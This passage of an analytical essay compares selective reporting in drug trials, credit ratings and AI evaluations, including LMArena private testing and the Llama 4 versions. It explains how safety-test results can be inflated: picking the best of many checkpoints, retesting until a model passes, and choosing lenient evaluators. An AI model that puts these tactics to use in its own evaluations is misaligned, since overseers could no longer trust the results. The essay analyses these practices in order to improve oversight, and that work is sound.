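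The main switch was easy to miss because the paper's text gave the result for a different measure where a reader would expect the planned one. The plan counted patients as responders if their score on a depression scale fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. By that measure, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 11% of the time, which is not significant. The measure used in the text counted only patients who ended at 8 or below, and the figure was 2%.

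If the 27 outcomes were unrelated, a useless drug would usually produce fewer than four favourable results by chance. But many of the outcomes were different ways of scoring the same teenagers' depression, so one lucky draw of patients could have produced several favourable results together.

The article also described paroxetine as generally well tolerated. According to Jureidini and colleagues, at least eight of the 93 teenagers on paroxetine had harmed themselves or reported new suicidal thoughts, compared with one of the 87 on the placebo.

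Defenders of the article pointed out that its main table gave all eight results correctly. The authors later explained that they believed the drug worked and that their chosen scale had failed to detect its effect. They may have been sincere, but people who sincerely believe in a drug have a strong reason to keep looking for an outcome that supports their belief.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed GSK's data according to the original plan. Scores on the depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. The difference of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance, and the plan had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. In its report on the trial, GSK stated that staff had chosen the extra outcomes before they knew who had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence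 of this but did not receive it.

The re-analysts also found more harm than the article had reported. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that they could read the original case forms for about a third of the patients, and decided that some events recorded as "mood lability" should have been classed as suicidality.

GSK paid $3 billion in 2012 to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents. The journal first attached a warning to the Study 329 article in 2025. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking to force a retraction in March 2026, and that the journal's own investigation was continuing.

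### The rules on registration

Registration means publicly filing a study's plan before anyone knows the results. A public list of trials lets readers see which trials never produced an article, and a dated list of each trial's outcomes lets them see which outcomes the researchers changed. The FDA already had both lists for the trials in its files, but few doctors read those files.

A 1997 US law led to the creation of ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that initially covered trials in serious or life-threatening diseases. Since 2005, most major medical journals have required registration as a condition of publication. Each entry must give the trial's primary and secondary outcomes, when the researchers will measure them, the design and the source of funding. A 2007 US law also required companies and universities to post the results of many trials there, generally within a year of completion,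 whether or not a journal published them.

Compliance was poor at first. NEJM Clinician summarises a check of 323 trials that 40 leading journals published in 2008, three years after the journals' registration rule began. Researchers had not registered 28% of the trials and had registered another 14% only after completion. Fewer than half were adequately registered, and the journals could have enforced their rule by rejecting the trials that were not.

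The duty to post results had a similar history. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford reported in *The Lancet* that 41% of the trials covered by the law had posted results on time, and 64% had posted them either on time or late. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not fined anyone by April 2021, when it sent its first formal notice of non-compliance, more than 13 years after the law passed.

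### Fewer successes after 2000

Heart research provides striking evidence for registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials funded by the US government's heart and lung institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

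Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, not far below the 57% of the earlier period. That freedom may explain the earlier period's higher success rate.

But registration began in 2000 in these data, so nobody can separate its effect from the effects of other changes around that time. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin raise both points and say they cannot show that registration caused the change.

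The outcomes that the trials measured had also changed. Going by the paper's list of trials, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with about four of the 25 later ones. Surrogates are easier to improve than survival. This change can't fully explain the drop in successes, though, because among the trials that counted illness or deaths, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

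Antidepressants allow a more direct comparison because the FDA's files again list every trial. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 paper with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) were reported accurately in journals, compared with 11% of those for the older drugs, by the update's count.

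The inflation of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. But the newer drugs also had smaller effects (0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals), so as a share of the effect in the FDA's files, the inflation fell only from about a third to about a fifth.

The update lists registry numbers for 22 of its 30 trials. All 22 were published in journals, compared with two of the other eight. This is only suggestive evidence that registration leads to publication, because the unregistered trials may be older, from a time when companies published fewer failures. Registration also did not guarantee an honest article. Two registered trials of desvenlafaxine that the FDA judged negative were published with significant results.

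### Who checks the registry?

A registered plan helps only if someone compares it with the published article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five had endorsed a reporting standard that lets authors change the planned outcomes as long as they say so.

Of 67 trials, 58 had undeclared changes to their planned outcomes. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without declaring them as new. These figures count every undeclared change, including trivial ones, and the project did not test whether the changes made the treatments look better. But not all the changes seem trivial, since 13 trials failed to report at least one planned primary outcome.

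The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, but took 150 days on average. The *New England Journal* told the team that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it left the main results unaffected.

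Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, far less time than running one. The team later learned of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had identified. Registration had made misreporting easy to detect but had not given anyone both the power and the wish to correct it.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

The clearest case of selective publication in AI concerns LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined records of two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the site let some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March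 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories.

Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and their complaint grew out of that experience. They also ran an experiment that anyone with access could repeat, entering two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site that they were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them.

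Each identical copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If that is the usual 95% margin, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues give a larger gain, about 50 points for 20 versions in one part of the paper and about 100 points for ten versions in another. These figures are inconsistent, but both are too large to come from noise alone, so Singh and colleagues must be assuming that the versions differ in quality.

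If the versions truly differ in quality, part of the gain is real, because the developer has found a better model. When those differences are about as large as the noise, roughly half of the winner's advantage is real and the rest is luck. Users benefit from the real improvement only if the developer releases the winner, and Meta did not release the version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had entered.

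Private testing also gives the developer training data, because each version it enters collects more of the questions that users ask on the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely resembles the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data.

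Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena replied that any developer could submit models, so it was not treating developers unfairly if some submitted more than others. It also said that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense, but promised to change how it chose which models to compare.

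Most users don't need the scores of 26 abandoned models, but they do need to know that there were 26, because otherwise they cannot tell how much of the published score to attribute to luck. A leaderboard could also discard the votes from private testing and score the chosen model again using only new votes. Selection would not inflate the new score, so readers would not need to know about the other models.

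### What system cards leave out

A system card is more like a drug company's journal article than a registry entry, since the developer writes it after seeing the results. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports, published between 2023 and February 2025, on evaluations of leading models. They scored each report on nine kinds of information, giving 0 if the information was missing, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one.

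| Information in the report | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they did it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choice of method | 1.10 |
| Review of the work, and ways to correct it | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions behind the test | 0.56 |
| Access to the model, time and computing | 0.35 |
| How the testers were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

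The average was 0.86. Reports by outside testers scored slightly higher (about 0.98) than those by developers (about 0.80), but all the outside testers' reports scored zero on how the testers were chosen and paid. Google's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests the company had no fixed standard. The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the tests were. They are also nearly two years old, and the cards for current models are much longer.

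Staufer and colleagues propose a standard form, the audit card, which a developer could publish separately or include in its system card. It asks for the reasons, assumptions and limitations behind an evaluation, along with the other six kinds of information in the table. An empty box on a form is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a report. A reader could learn from the card, for example, that testers had three days and no access to the version of the model without safeguards.

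But the form has no main heading for tests that the developer ran and did not report. A developer that ran ten evaluations could fill in every box truthfully for the four it published and not mention the other six. The five medical journals studied in *COMPare* had endorsed a standard that also depended on authors' candour, and it worked only to the extent that the journals were willing to enforce it.

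Some AI researchers register their studies voluntarily, as Active Site did for its laboratory trial with novices, but developers have no general duty to register a safety evaluation before they run it. The idea of a registry is spreading in neighbouring fields. *Accelerate AI Trust*, by Vulcano, Holmes and colleagues, calls for a registry of the successes and failures of AI tools used in running clinical trials, kept by a body with no commercial stake in the results. It would cover the tools' performance in use but not safety tests of the models themselves.

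### Tests that run hundreds of times

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and may run the same safety test on hundreds of them. If it had to register and publish every run, readers would get more numbers than they could use, and competitors would learn how the company trains its models. Most of these runs also don't bias the score that the developer reports. A developer that picks a checkpoint for its coding ability can report that checkpoint's safety score without selection bias, however many others it has tested, as long as chance errors in the coding and safety scores are unrelated.

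A safety score tends to overstate a model's safety when the developer uses it to help decide which checkpoint to release. Suppose 200 checkpoints would each refuse 95% of dangerous requests, and the test's noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest-scoring checkpoint would appear to refuse nearly 98%, so the reported failure rate would be less than half the true one. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, which makes the real error smaller, but readers can't estimate it unless the developer publishes the number of runs. In a test of dangerous capabilities, choosing the lowest-scoring checkpoint makes the model look less capable than it is.

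A pass mark creates a similar problem, because a developer can keep making small changes to a model and testing it again until it passes. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck each time, it will pass at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Drug companies can also repeat a failed trial, but each attempt needs hundreds of patients and may take years, while a developer can repeat many safety tests the same afternoon.

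Registration would therefore need different rules for the final evaluation and for the runs during training. Before the final evaluation, the developer would file the exact version of the model, the list of tests, the settings, the number of attempts and the pass marks. It would then publish a result for every test on the list. For the earlier runs, the developer would only need to log how many times it ran each test and whether the scores influenced the training or the choice of checkpoint. Medicine has a similar distinction. Vulcano and colleagues point out that the duty to report results does not extend to preclinical research, where negative results often go unpublished.

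The final evaluation would also need new questions. A checkpoint can score highest partly because it happens to do well on a test's particular questions, and it will do well on them again if the developer reruns the test. New questions would also help when a developer has changed the model after learning which test it was failing, as with SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The date on a registered plan would prove less for an AI evaluation than it does for a medical trial. A company can't easily run a secret trial on a thousand patients and then register it as new, because hospitals and ethics committees would know. An AI developer could run the whole evaluation privately, see that the model passes, and only then file the plan. An outside evaluator could prevent this by withholding the questions until the developer has filed its plan and handed over the final version of the model.

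## Choosing and paying the judge: issuer-paid credit ratings

An outside evaluator who keeps the questions secret may still be lenient with a developer that pays for the work and can hire someone else next time. Companies that sell bonds have chosen and paid their rating agencies for about 50 years. Economists have studied the consequences closely because a bond eventually either pays or defaults, and a large set of defaults shows whether the ratings were too generous.

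### How a rating became a licence to sell

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The scale runs from AAA at the top to D for default. Bonds rated BBB− or higher count as investment grade, and the rest are speculative, or "junk".

John Moody published the first ratings of corporate bonds in 1909, in a book that graded most of the listed American railway bonds. He relied largely on public information, and no law required anyone to use his grades, but investors evidently valued them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, its yield rose, meaning that investors demanded a higher return for holding it.

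For the next 60 years agencies mainly sold their ratings to investors. Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* explains that this business was vulnerable because subscribers could pass ratings on to others who had not paid, which cheap photocopying made easy. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, an agency could publish its ratings to everyone at once and still get paid. It could also ask the issuer for information that the public never saw.

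Issuers were willing to pay because a better rating saves them far more than the fee. In 2008 S&P's list price for rating most corporate bonds was up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed. For a $500 million bond, that is a one-time fee of at most $212,500, while a yield 0.1 percentage points lower saves the issuer $500,000 a year.

Regulators then made ratings hard to do without. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using them to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against the bonds they owned. It accepted only the ratings of "nationally recognized" agencies, at first S&P, Moody's and Fitch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024), the SEC never defined the term or explained how another agency could qualify, and Congress created a registration process only in 2006. Other rules and contracts stopped many pension funds,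 insurers and money market funds from buying bonds below a certain grade.

Issuers had come to need an investment-grade rating to sell to much of the market, so the rating would have been valuable to them even if investors learned nothing from it. Some investors wanted generous ratings too. A fund manager who is allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds can earn more by buying a risky bond that an agency has rated too highly.

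### Building a bond to fit the grade

The agencies' largest failure involved bonds backed by pools of other debts. To create a mortgage-backed bond, an arranger, usually an investment bank, pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first and reach the top one only after wiping out everything below it. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) uses the same structure with a pool of existing bonds or loans, often including tranches of mortgage bonds.

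Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how a CDO got its ratings. Mortgage bonds went through much the same process, which looked roughly like this for a pool of $1 billion:

1. The arranger ran the proposed pool through the agency's own software, which the agency gave away free. Suppose the model estimated that in an extremely bad scenario the pool would lose 30% of its value. The top $700 million would survive that scenario and could be rated AAA.
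2. The arranger changed the mix of loans or the size of the tranches until the AAA part was as large as the model allowed. A tranche built this way only just qualified for its grade.
3. The arranger sent the plan to one or more agencies. The pool was often incomplete at this stage, so analysts rated the loans that the arranger expected to buy.
4. The two sides discussed the assumptions. If the agency could be persuaded that losses would reach only 20%, the AAA part grew to $800 million.
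5. If they could not agree, the arranger could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency. The first agency typically got its full fee only if it issued the rating.

An agency that was too strict risked losing much more than one fee, because a few arrangers controlled most of the business. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the SEC examined in 2008, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals. Annual issuance of mortgage bonds without government backing grew ninefold between 2000 and 2006, to more than $1.1 trillion, and by early 2007 ratings of such complex products brought in 53% of Moody's revenue. In April 2007 an analyst at one of the agencies wrote in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Within two years the agencies had downgraded many AAA tranches to junk.

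### Shopping or inflation

Economists have two main explanations for generous ratings. One is ratings shopping, in which an issuer asks several agencies for ratings and publishes only the highest, like a developer that reports the best of several test runs. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that this can make ratings too high even if every agency is honest, because agencies make random errors and the highest rating tends to be one that erred upward. If three honest agencies' estimates of the share of a product that can safely be rated AAA vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest will be about 4 points too high on average. Estimates differ more for more complex products, so their issuers gain more from shopping.

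In the other explanation, agencies knowingly grade too high because they fear losing clients. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) combines this motive with shopping in one model. An agency examines an investment and gets a signal, which may be wrong, of whether the investment is good or bad. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it. An agency that gives a high rating to an investment that later defaults loses some of its reputation and therefore some future income.

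In a simplified example, half of all investments are bad, and an agency whose signals are right 80% of the time sees a bad signal. If a quarter of bad investments default, a high rating has a 20% chance of being followed by a default. The agency would then lose $3 million of future income, so the expected cost of inflating the rating is $600,000, and an agency offered a fee of $400,000 does better to be honest. In a boom, only a tenth of bad investments might default. The expected cost then falls to $240,000, and the same agency inflates the rating. In the model, agencies also inflate ratings more for large and regular clients, and when more investors take ratings at face value. Investors can be worse off with two agencies than with one, because the issuer can turn to the second agency.

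The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| | Shopping among honest agencies | Inflation by agencies that fear losing clients |
|---|---|---|
| An agency's departures from its own model | No reason to favour the issuer | Mostly in the issuer's favour |
| Bonds with ratings from two agencies | Safer than those with one, since the issuer did not hide the second opinion | Not necessarily safer |
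| Where ratings are worst | Complex products | Booms, and large or regular clients |
| Remedy | Publish every rating an issuer asked for | Pay the agency whatever its verdict |

### S&P changes who pays

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which created a natural experiment. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change.

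S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest, or about $222,000 in 2010 dollars. It occurred only among bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating or probably paid higher fees. Ratings shopping cannot easily explain the increase, since both agencies had rated every bond in the comparison.

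The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely in predicting defaults once issuers paid them. If companies that were sounder than they looked could now show an agency their private accounts, their ratings should have risen. The companies with the most to gain from a better rating also had the most reason to share those accounts, so the pattern that Jiang and colleagues attribute to conflicts of interest might partly reflect better information. It is well established that the switch raised ratings, but researchers still disagree about how it affected their quality.

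### Adding to the model's answer

The evidence on CDOs is harder to explain innocently. Griffin and Tang obtained data from one of the three big agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including the result of the agency's own model for each. To check that the model was reasonable, they built a simple simulation from the same data. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation between the model's results and the share of each CDO that the agency actually rated AAA was only 0.49.

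When the agency departed from its model, it favoured the issuer 84% of the time. The average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the share of a CDO rated AAA. For the fifth of deals with the lowest AAA shares under the model, the model's average was 42.6%, but the agency approved 69.4%. For the fifth with the highest, the model's average was about 85% and the agency added almost nothing. As a result, very different pools ended up with AAA tranches of fairly similar size.

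Griffin and Tang found that good reasons for the adjustments, such as insurance against losses or an experienced manager, did not explain them. The agency also later downgraded CDOs with large adjustments more severely than the others. An agency could reasonably argue that models are crude and that it employs analysts to correct them, but if the analysts had known something that the model did not, the CDOs with large adjustments should have held up as well as the rest.

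Griffin and Tang also found that the agency had not applied its published standard for AAA. Of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007, only 1.4% met the AAA standard for default risk, and more than 90% met only the AA standard, one category lower. If the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average. They estimated the resulting difference in value at about $86 billion across all 916 deals.

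*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second opinion. If issuers had only been shopping for the best rating among honest agencies that disagreed, the tranches with two ratings should have defaulted less often. The agencies also tended to adjust their results upwards when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which honest agencies would not keep doing.

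Ratings shopping probably played a part below AAA. A study of mortgage bonds quoted by Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, found that tranches below AAA with a single rating lost much more than those with several. Shopping and inflation can occur together, and an agency that knows its clients are shopping has more reason to inflate its ratings.

### A third competitor

Legislators long hoped that competition would make rating agencies more careful. In 2007 Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, suggested in a memorandum that it might make them less careful. He had an obvious interest in that view, but researchers could test it because Fitch, a rival agency, had grown faster in some industries than in others. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007.

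Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's market share to study corporate ratings by S&P and Moody's. As Fitch's share of an industry rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings there, and their ratings became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

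Ratings shopping is an unlikely cause, because S&P and Moody's rate almost every publicly issued corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn favour a reputational explanation. An agency protects its reputation because it expects future profits from it, and a new competitor weakens that incentive by reducing those profits.

Fitch may have expanded fastest in industries that differed in ways the data do not capture. Becker and Milbourn tested for several such differences, including growth in borrowing and profitability, and found no sign of them. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used a different method to account for unobserved features of each industry, and found that the relation between Fitch's share and ratings disappeared. An earlier study of the insurance market also found that ratings became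 more informative when S&P began to compete with the only existing agency. The case against competition is therefore much weaker than the case against the upward adjustments to CDOs.

### What the client's money buys

Some agencies still charge investors, the best known being Egan-Jones. An agency that issuers do not pay may be slower to warn of trouble. Huang and Wang, accounting researchers in Hong Kong, describe a study of 177 companies that committed accounting fraud between 1999 and 2018 and had ratings from both Egan-Jones and S&P, which charges issuers. On average, S&P's first warning, such as a downgrade, came 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones's.

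The researchers attribute the lead to private information. A company that hires S&P gives it budgets, forecasts and loan agreements under a confidentiality agreement, and S&P's analysts visit the site and question the top managers. A fraudulent company will hide the fraud, but the analysts may notice inconsistencies in what it tells them.

The gain in accuracy was small. A model based on other warning signs, such as share prices and analysts' recommendations, classified 54% of companies correctly as honest or fraudulent. Adding S&P's warnings improved this by 2.5%, and adding Egan-Jones's improved it by about 1%. The two agencies differ in more than who pays them, so private information may not account for the whole gap. S&P's access to private information helped it with ordinary companies, each of which provides a small part of its revenue. That is weak evidence of how it would treat an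 investment bank that brings it dozens of deals a year.

Investor-paid ratings can also be biased. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which investors bound by rating rules would most like permission to buy. Whoever pays for a grade may want a high one as long as a rule attaches privileges to it.

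Incompetence may also explain bad ratings. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) looks at the two years from July 2007, when almost nobody issued new subprime mortgage bonds, so S&P could not win new fees by rating generously. In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS listed 257 existing subprime mortgage bonds that they expected to lose all their principal. S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade, and all 257 eventually failed. Lucas, who wrote some of the UBS research he relies on, concludes that S&P's analysts had lost the skill to judge credit after decades of not needing it.

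The agencies may have had a motive besides fees for delaying downgrades, since a quick downgrade would have amounted to admitting that the original rating was wrong at a time when lawsuits were likely. Still, removing a reason to inflate ratings does not by itself make an agency able to judge risk. The agencies' defenders add that many other people also expected house prices to keep rising.

Mandel, who defends issuer-pays, points out that even among the mortgage bonds and CDOs rated in 2006, those with higher grades defaulted less often over the next ten years, so the ranking was informative. But ratings can all be too high and still rank bonds correctly, and the rules on what insurers may buy depend on the grade rather than the ranking. Mandel also argues that investors partly correct for inflated ratings by demanding higher yields on those bonds. Professional investors may do this, but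 the pension savers whose money they manage mostly cannot.

### The reforms

The first reform addressed fees that depended on the rating. In 2008 the three big agencies agreed with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, that issuers would pay them upfront, regardless of the rating they proposed. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide the ratings they dislike. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require every rating an issuer requests to be published. They add that an agency sure of its fee may put less work into its analysis, so someone would have to check its methods.

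Agencies had already promised to separate sales from analysis, so that the people who rated a bond did not negotiate the fee for rating it. In 2008 the SEC found that some agencies had broken their own policies by letting important participants in the rating process join discussions about fees. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the SEC an office to inspect agencies and the power to revoke their registration. The act also required agencies to disclose their methods and to have independent members make up at least half of each board. In a February 2024 report on its inspections, the SEC listed nine failures to deal properly with conflicts of interest.

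Congress also tried to make agencies liable as experts, like accountants, for errors in the documents used to sell bonds. The agencies then refused to let issuers include their ratings in those documents, which threatened to shut down the market for asset-backed bonds. In 2010 the SEC suspended the requirement to include ratings for such bonds, and the suspension was still in effect in 2024. Other parts of the act made it easier to sue agencies, and Huang and Wang report that S&P became better at detecting fraud after the crisis while Egan-Jones did not. Greater liability is a plausible reason, but the comparison involves only two agencies.

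In a less direct reform, the act told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules, and most have done so. But when the Federal Reserve set up emergency lending to companies in 2020, it again required investment-grade ratings from the major agencies.

The European Union kept issuer-pays but limited how long an issuer can stay with one agency for some structured products, and required two ratings for such products. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) gives a reason for rotation. It found that companies that had been with an agency for longer had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. Bush considers the European approach more effective than the American one and would extend rotation to all structured products. But this is a legal judgement, and rotation has a drawback, as the fraud study shows, because a new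 agency has to learn from scratch what the old one knew about its client. A second rating gives little protection if both agencies are competing for the same clients, as the CDO results show.

The most radical American proposal, an amendment by Senator Al Franken, would have had a board, rather than the issuer, choose the agency for each new structured product. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to study the idea and allowed it to write the rules. The SEC's staff concluded in 2012 that assignment could reduce conflicts of interest, but that issuers might still shop for ratings by hiring additional agencies. The SEC never put the proposal into force. Mandel objects that agencies sure of their share of the work would have no reason to do it well. A trial could have settled whether this was true.

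An episode from 2011 suggests that the pressure to please issuers persisted after the new law. S&P made a procedural mistake and lost most of its business in a large segment of the commercial mortgage bond market. *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, by Baghai and Becker, compared S&P's later ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that S&P eased its standards relative to its competitors and won back some of the business.

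Since 2025 the worry has shifted to private ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors. American life insurers use them for loans that do not trade publicly, and a better rating lets an insurer hold less capital. In late 2025 the Bank for International Settlements warned that smaller agencies might be inflating their ratings, and Colm Kelleher, the chairman of UBS, compared shopping for private ratings to the subprime years. Outsiders cannot see these ratings, so Mandel's best argument for issuer-pays, that anyone can examine a published rating and hold the agency to it, does not apply. Outsiders also cannot repeat Jiang and colleagues' comparison without two ratings of the same loan.

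### Who hires the AI evaluator

AI developers also choose the outsiders who examine their models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, its members use third-party evaluators for three purposes. An evaluator may check the developer's own work, for example by rerunning a test in which a model scored just below a danger threshold. It may apply its own methods, as METR and Apollo Research do. Or it may supply expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons, and design tests for the developer's internal use.

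According to the Forum, developers look for evaluators with sound methods, expertise in the relevant risk, independent judgement and the ability to keep secrets. But they want to give evaluators only the minimum information necessary, and they decide when and how deeply to involve them. The Forum even allows a developer's own staff to do some of the open-ended testing it describes, if they are independent enough of the teams that ran the original tests. These requirements are reasonable for anyone handling a dangerous model before its release, but they would also allow a developer to pass over a strict evaluator without giving a reason, much as an arranger could take its next deal to another rating agency.

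The Forum says little about how to fund evaluators or what rules should govern sharing their findings, and lists both among the matters that still need work. In practice, an evaluator negotiates its funding, the sharing of its findings and its access to the model with the developer, in the one-off contracts that Brundage and colleagues described. Evaluators have seldom disclosed the terms in their reports.

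An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on developers for early access. A group that specialises in testing unreleased models has nothing to test without it, and a developer that has a new model every few months can soon withhold it. In Bolton and colleagues' terms, a developer is a large and regular client, and there are only a handful of developers. Like a rating agency, the evaluator has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to resist this pressure. But that reason may be weaker for an evaluator, because a dangerous ability it missed may never come to light, whereas a bond's default is public.

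Evaluators therefore have a clear incentive to soften findings, but there is no good public evidence that they have done so. Some have reported results that were awkward for the developer, as SecureBio did for an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. Such reports show that evaluators can publish bad news, at least about a problem the developer has since fixed, but they don't reveal how often an evaluator toned down a draft or agreed to leave something out.

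The studies of credit ratings suggest what evidence would show whether AI evaluators soften their findings. Jiang and colleagues compared two agencies' grades for the same bond, on nearly the same scale, before and after one agency changed who paid it. Griffin and Tang compared an agency's verdict with the result of its own method. AI evaluators seldom grade the same version of a model on a common scale, and few publish a rule before testing for how they will turn results into a verdict. Until they do, an outsider who suspects that a finding was softened has nothing to compare it with.

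For now, AI developers have less reason than bond issuers to shop for a lenient judge, because they can usually release a model without a passing grade from a private evaluator. If governments begin to require such a grade, they will give evaluators a secure income and developers a stronger reason to seek lenient evaluators, as the SEC did for rating agencies and bond issuers in 1975.

Access is a harder problem, because evaluators need it to do useful work. S&P learned more than Egan-Jones because its clients gave it access, and an AI evaluator with no ties to developers could test only the public version of a model. A contract signed before testing could guarantee the evaluator's fee, its access and its right to publish its findings. Like Cuomo's upfront payments, this would protect the evaluator's judgement of the current model, but the evaluator would still depend on the developer to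 invite it back for the next one.

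## Auditors assigned at random and paid from a common pool: the Gujarat experiment

An evaluator would have less reason to please a developer if the developer could not choose who tested its next model. American legislators considered such a rule for credit ratings but never used it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of such a rule for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers changed who chose and paid the factories' pollution auditors, then measured whether the auditors told the truth.

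### The old system

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's regulator, oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant in the later trial's sample hired a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample waste water and chimney gases, and report the readings to the regulator. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

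The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

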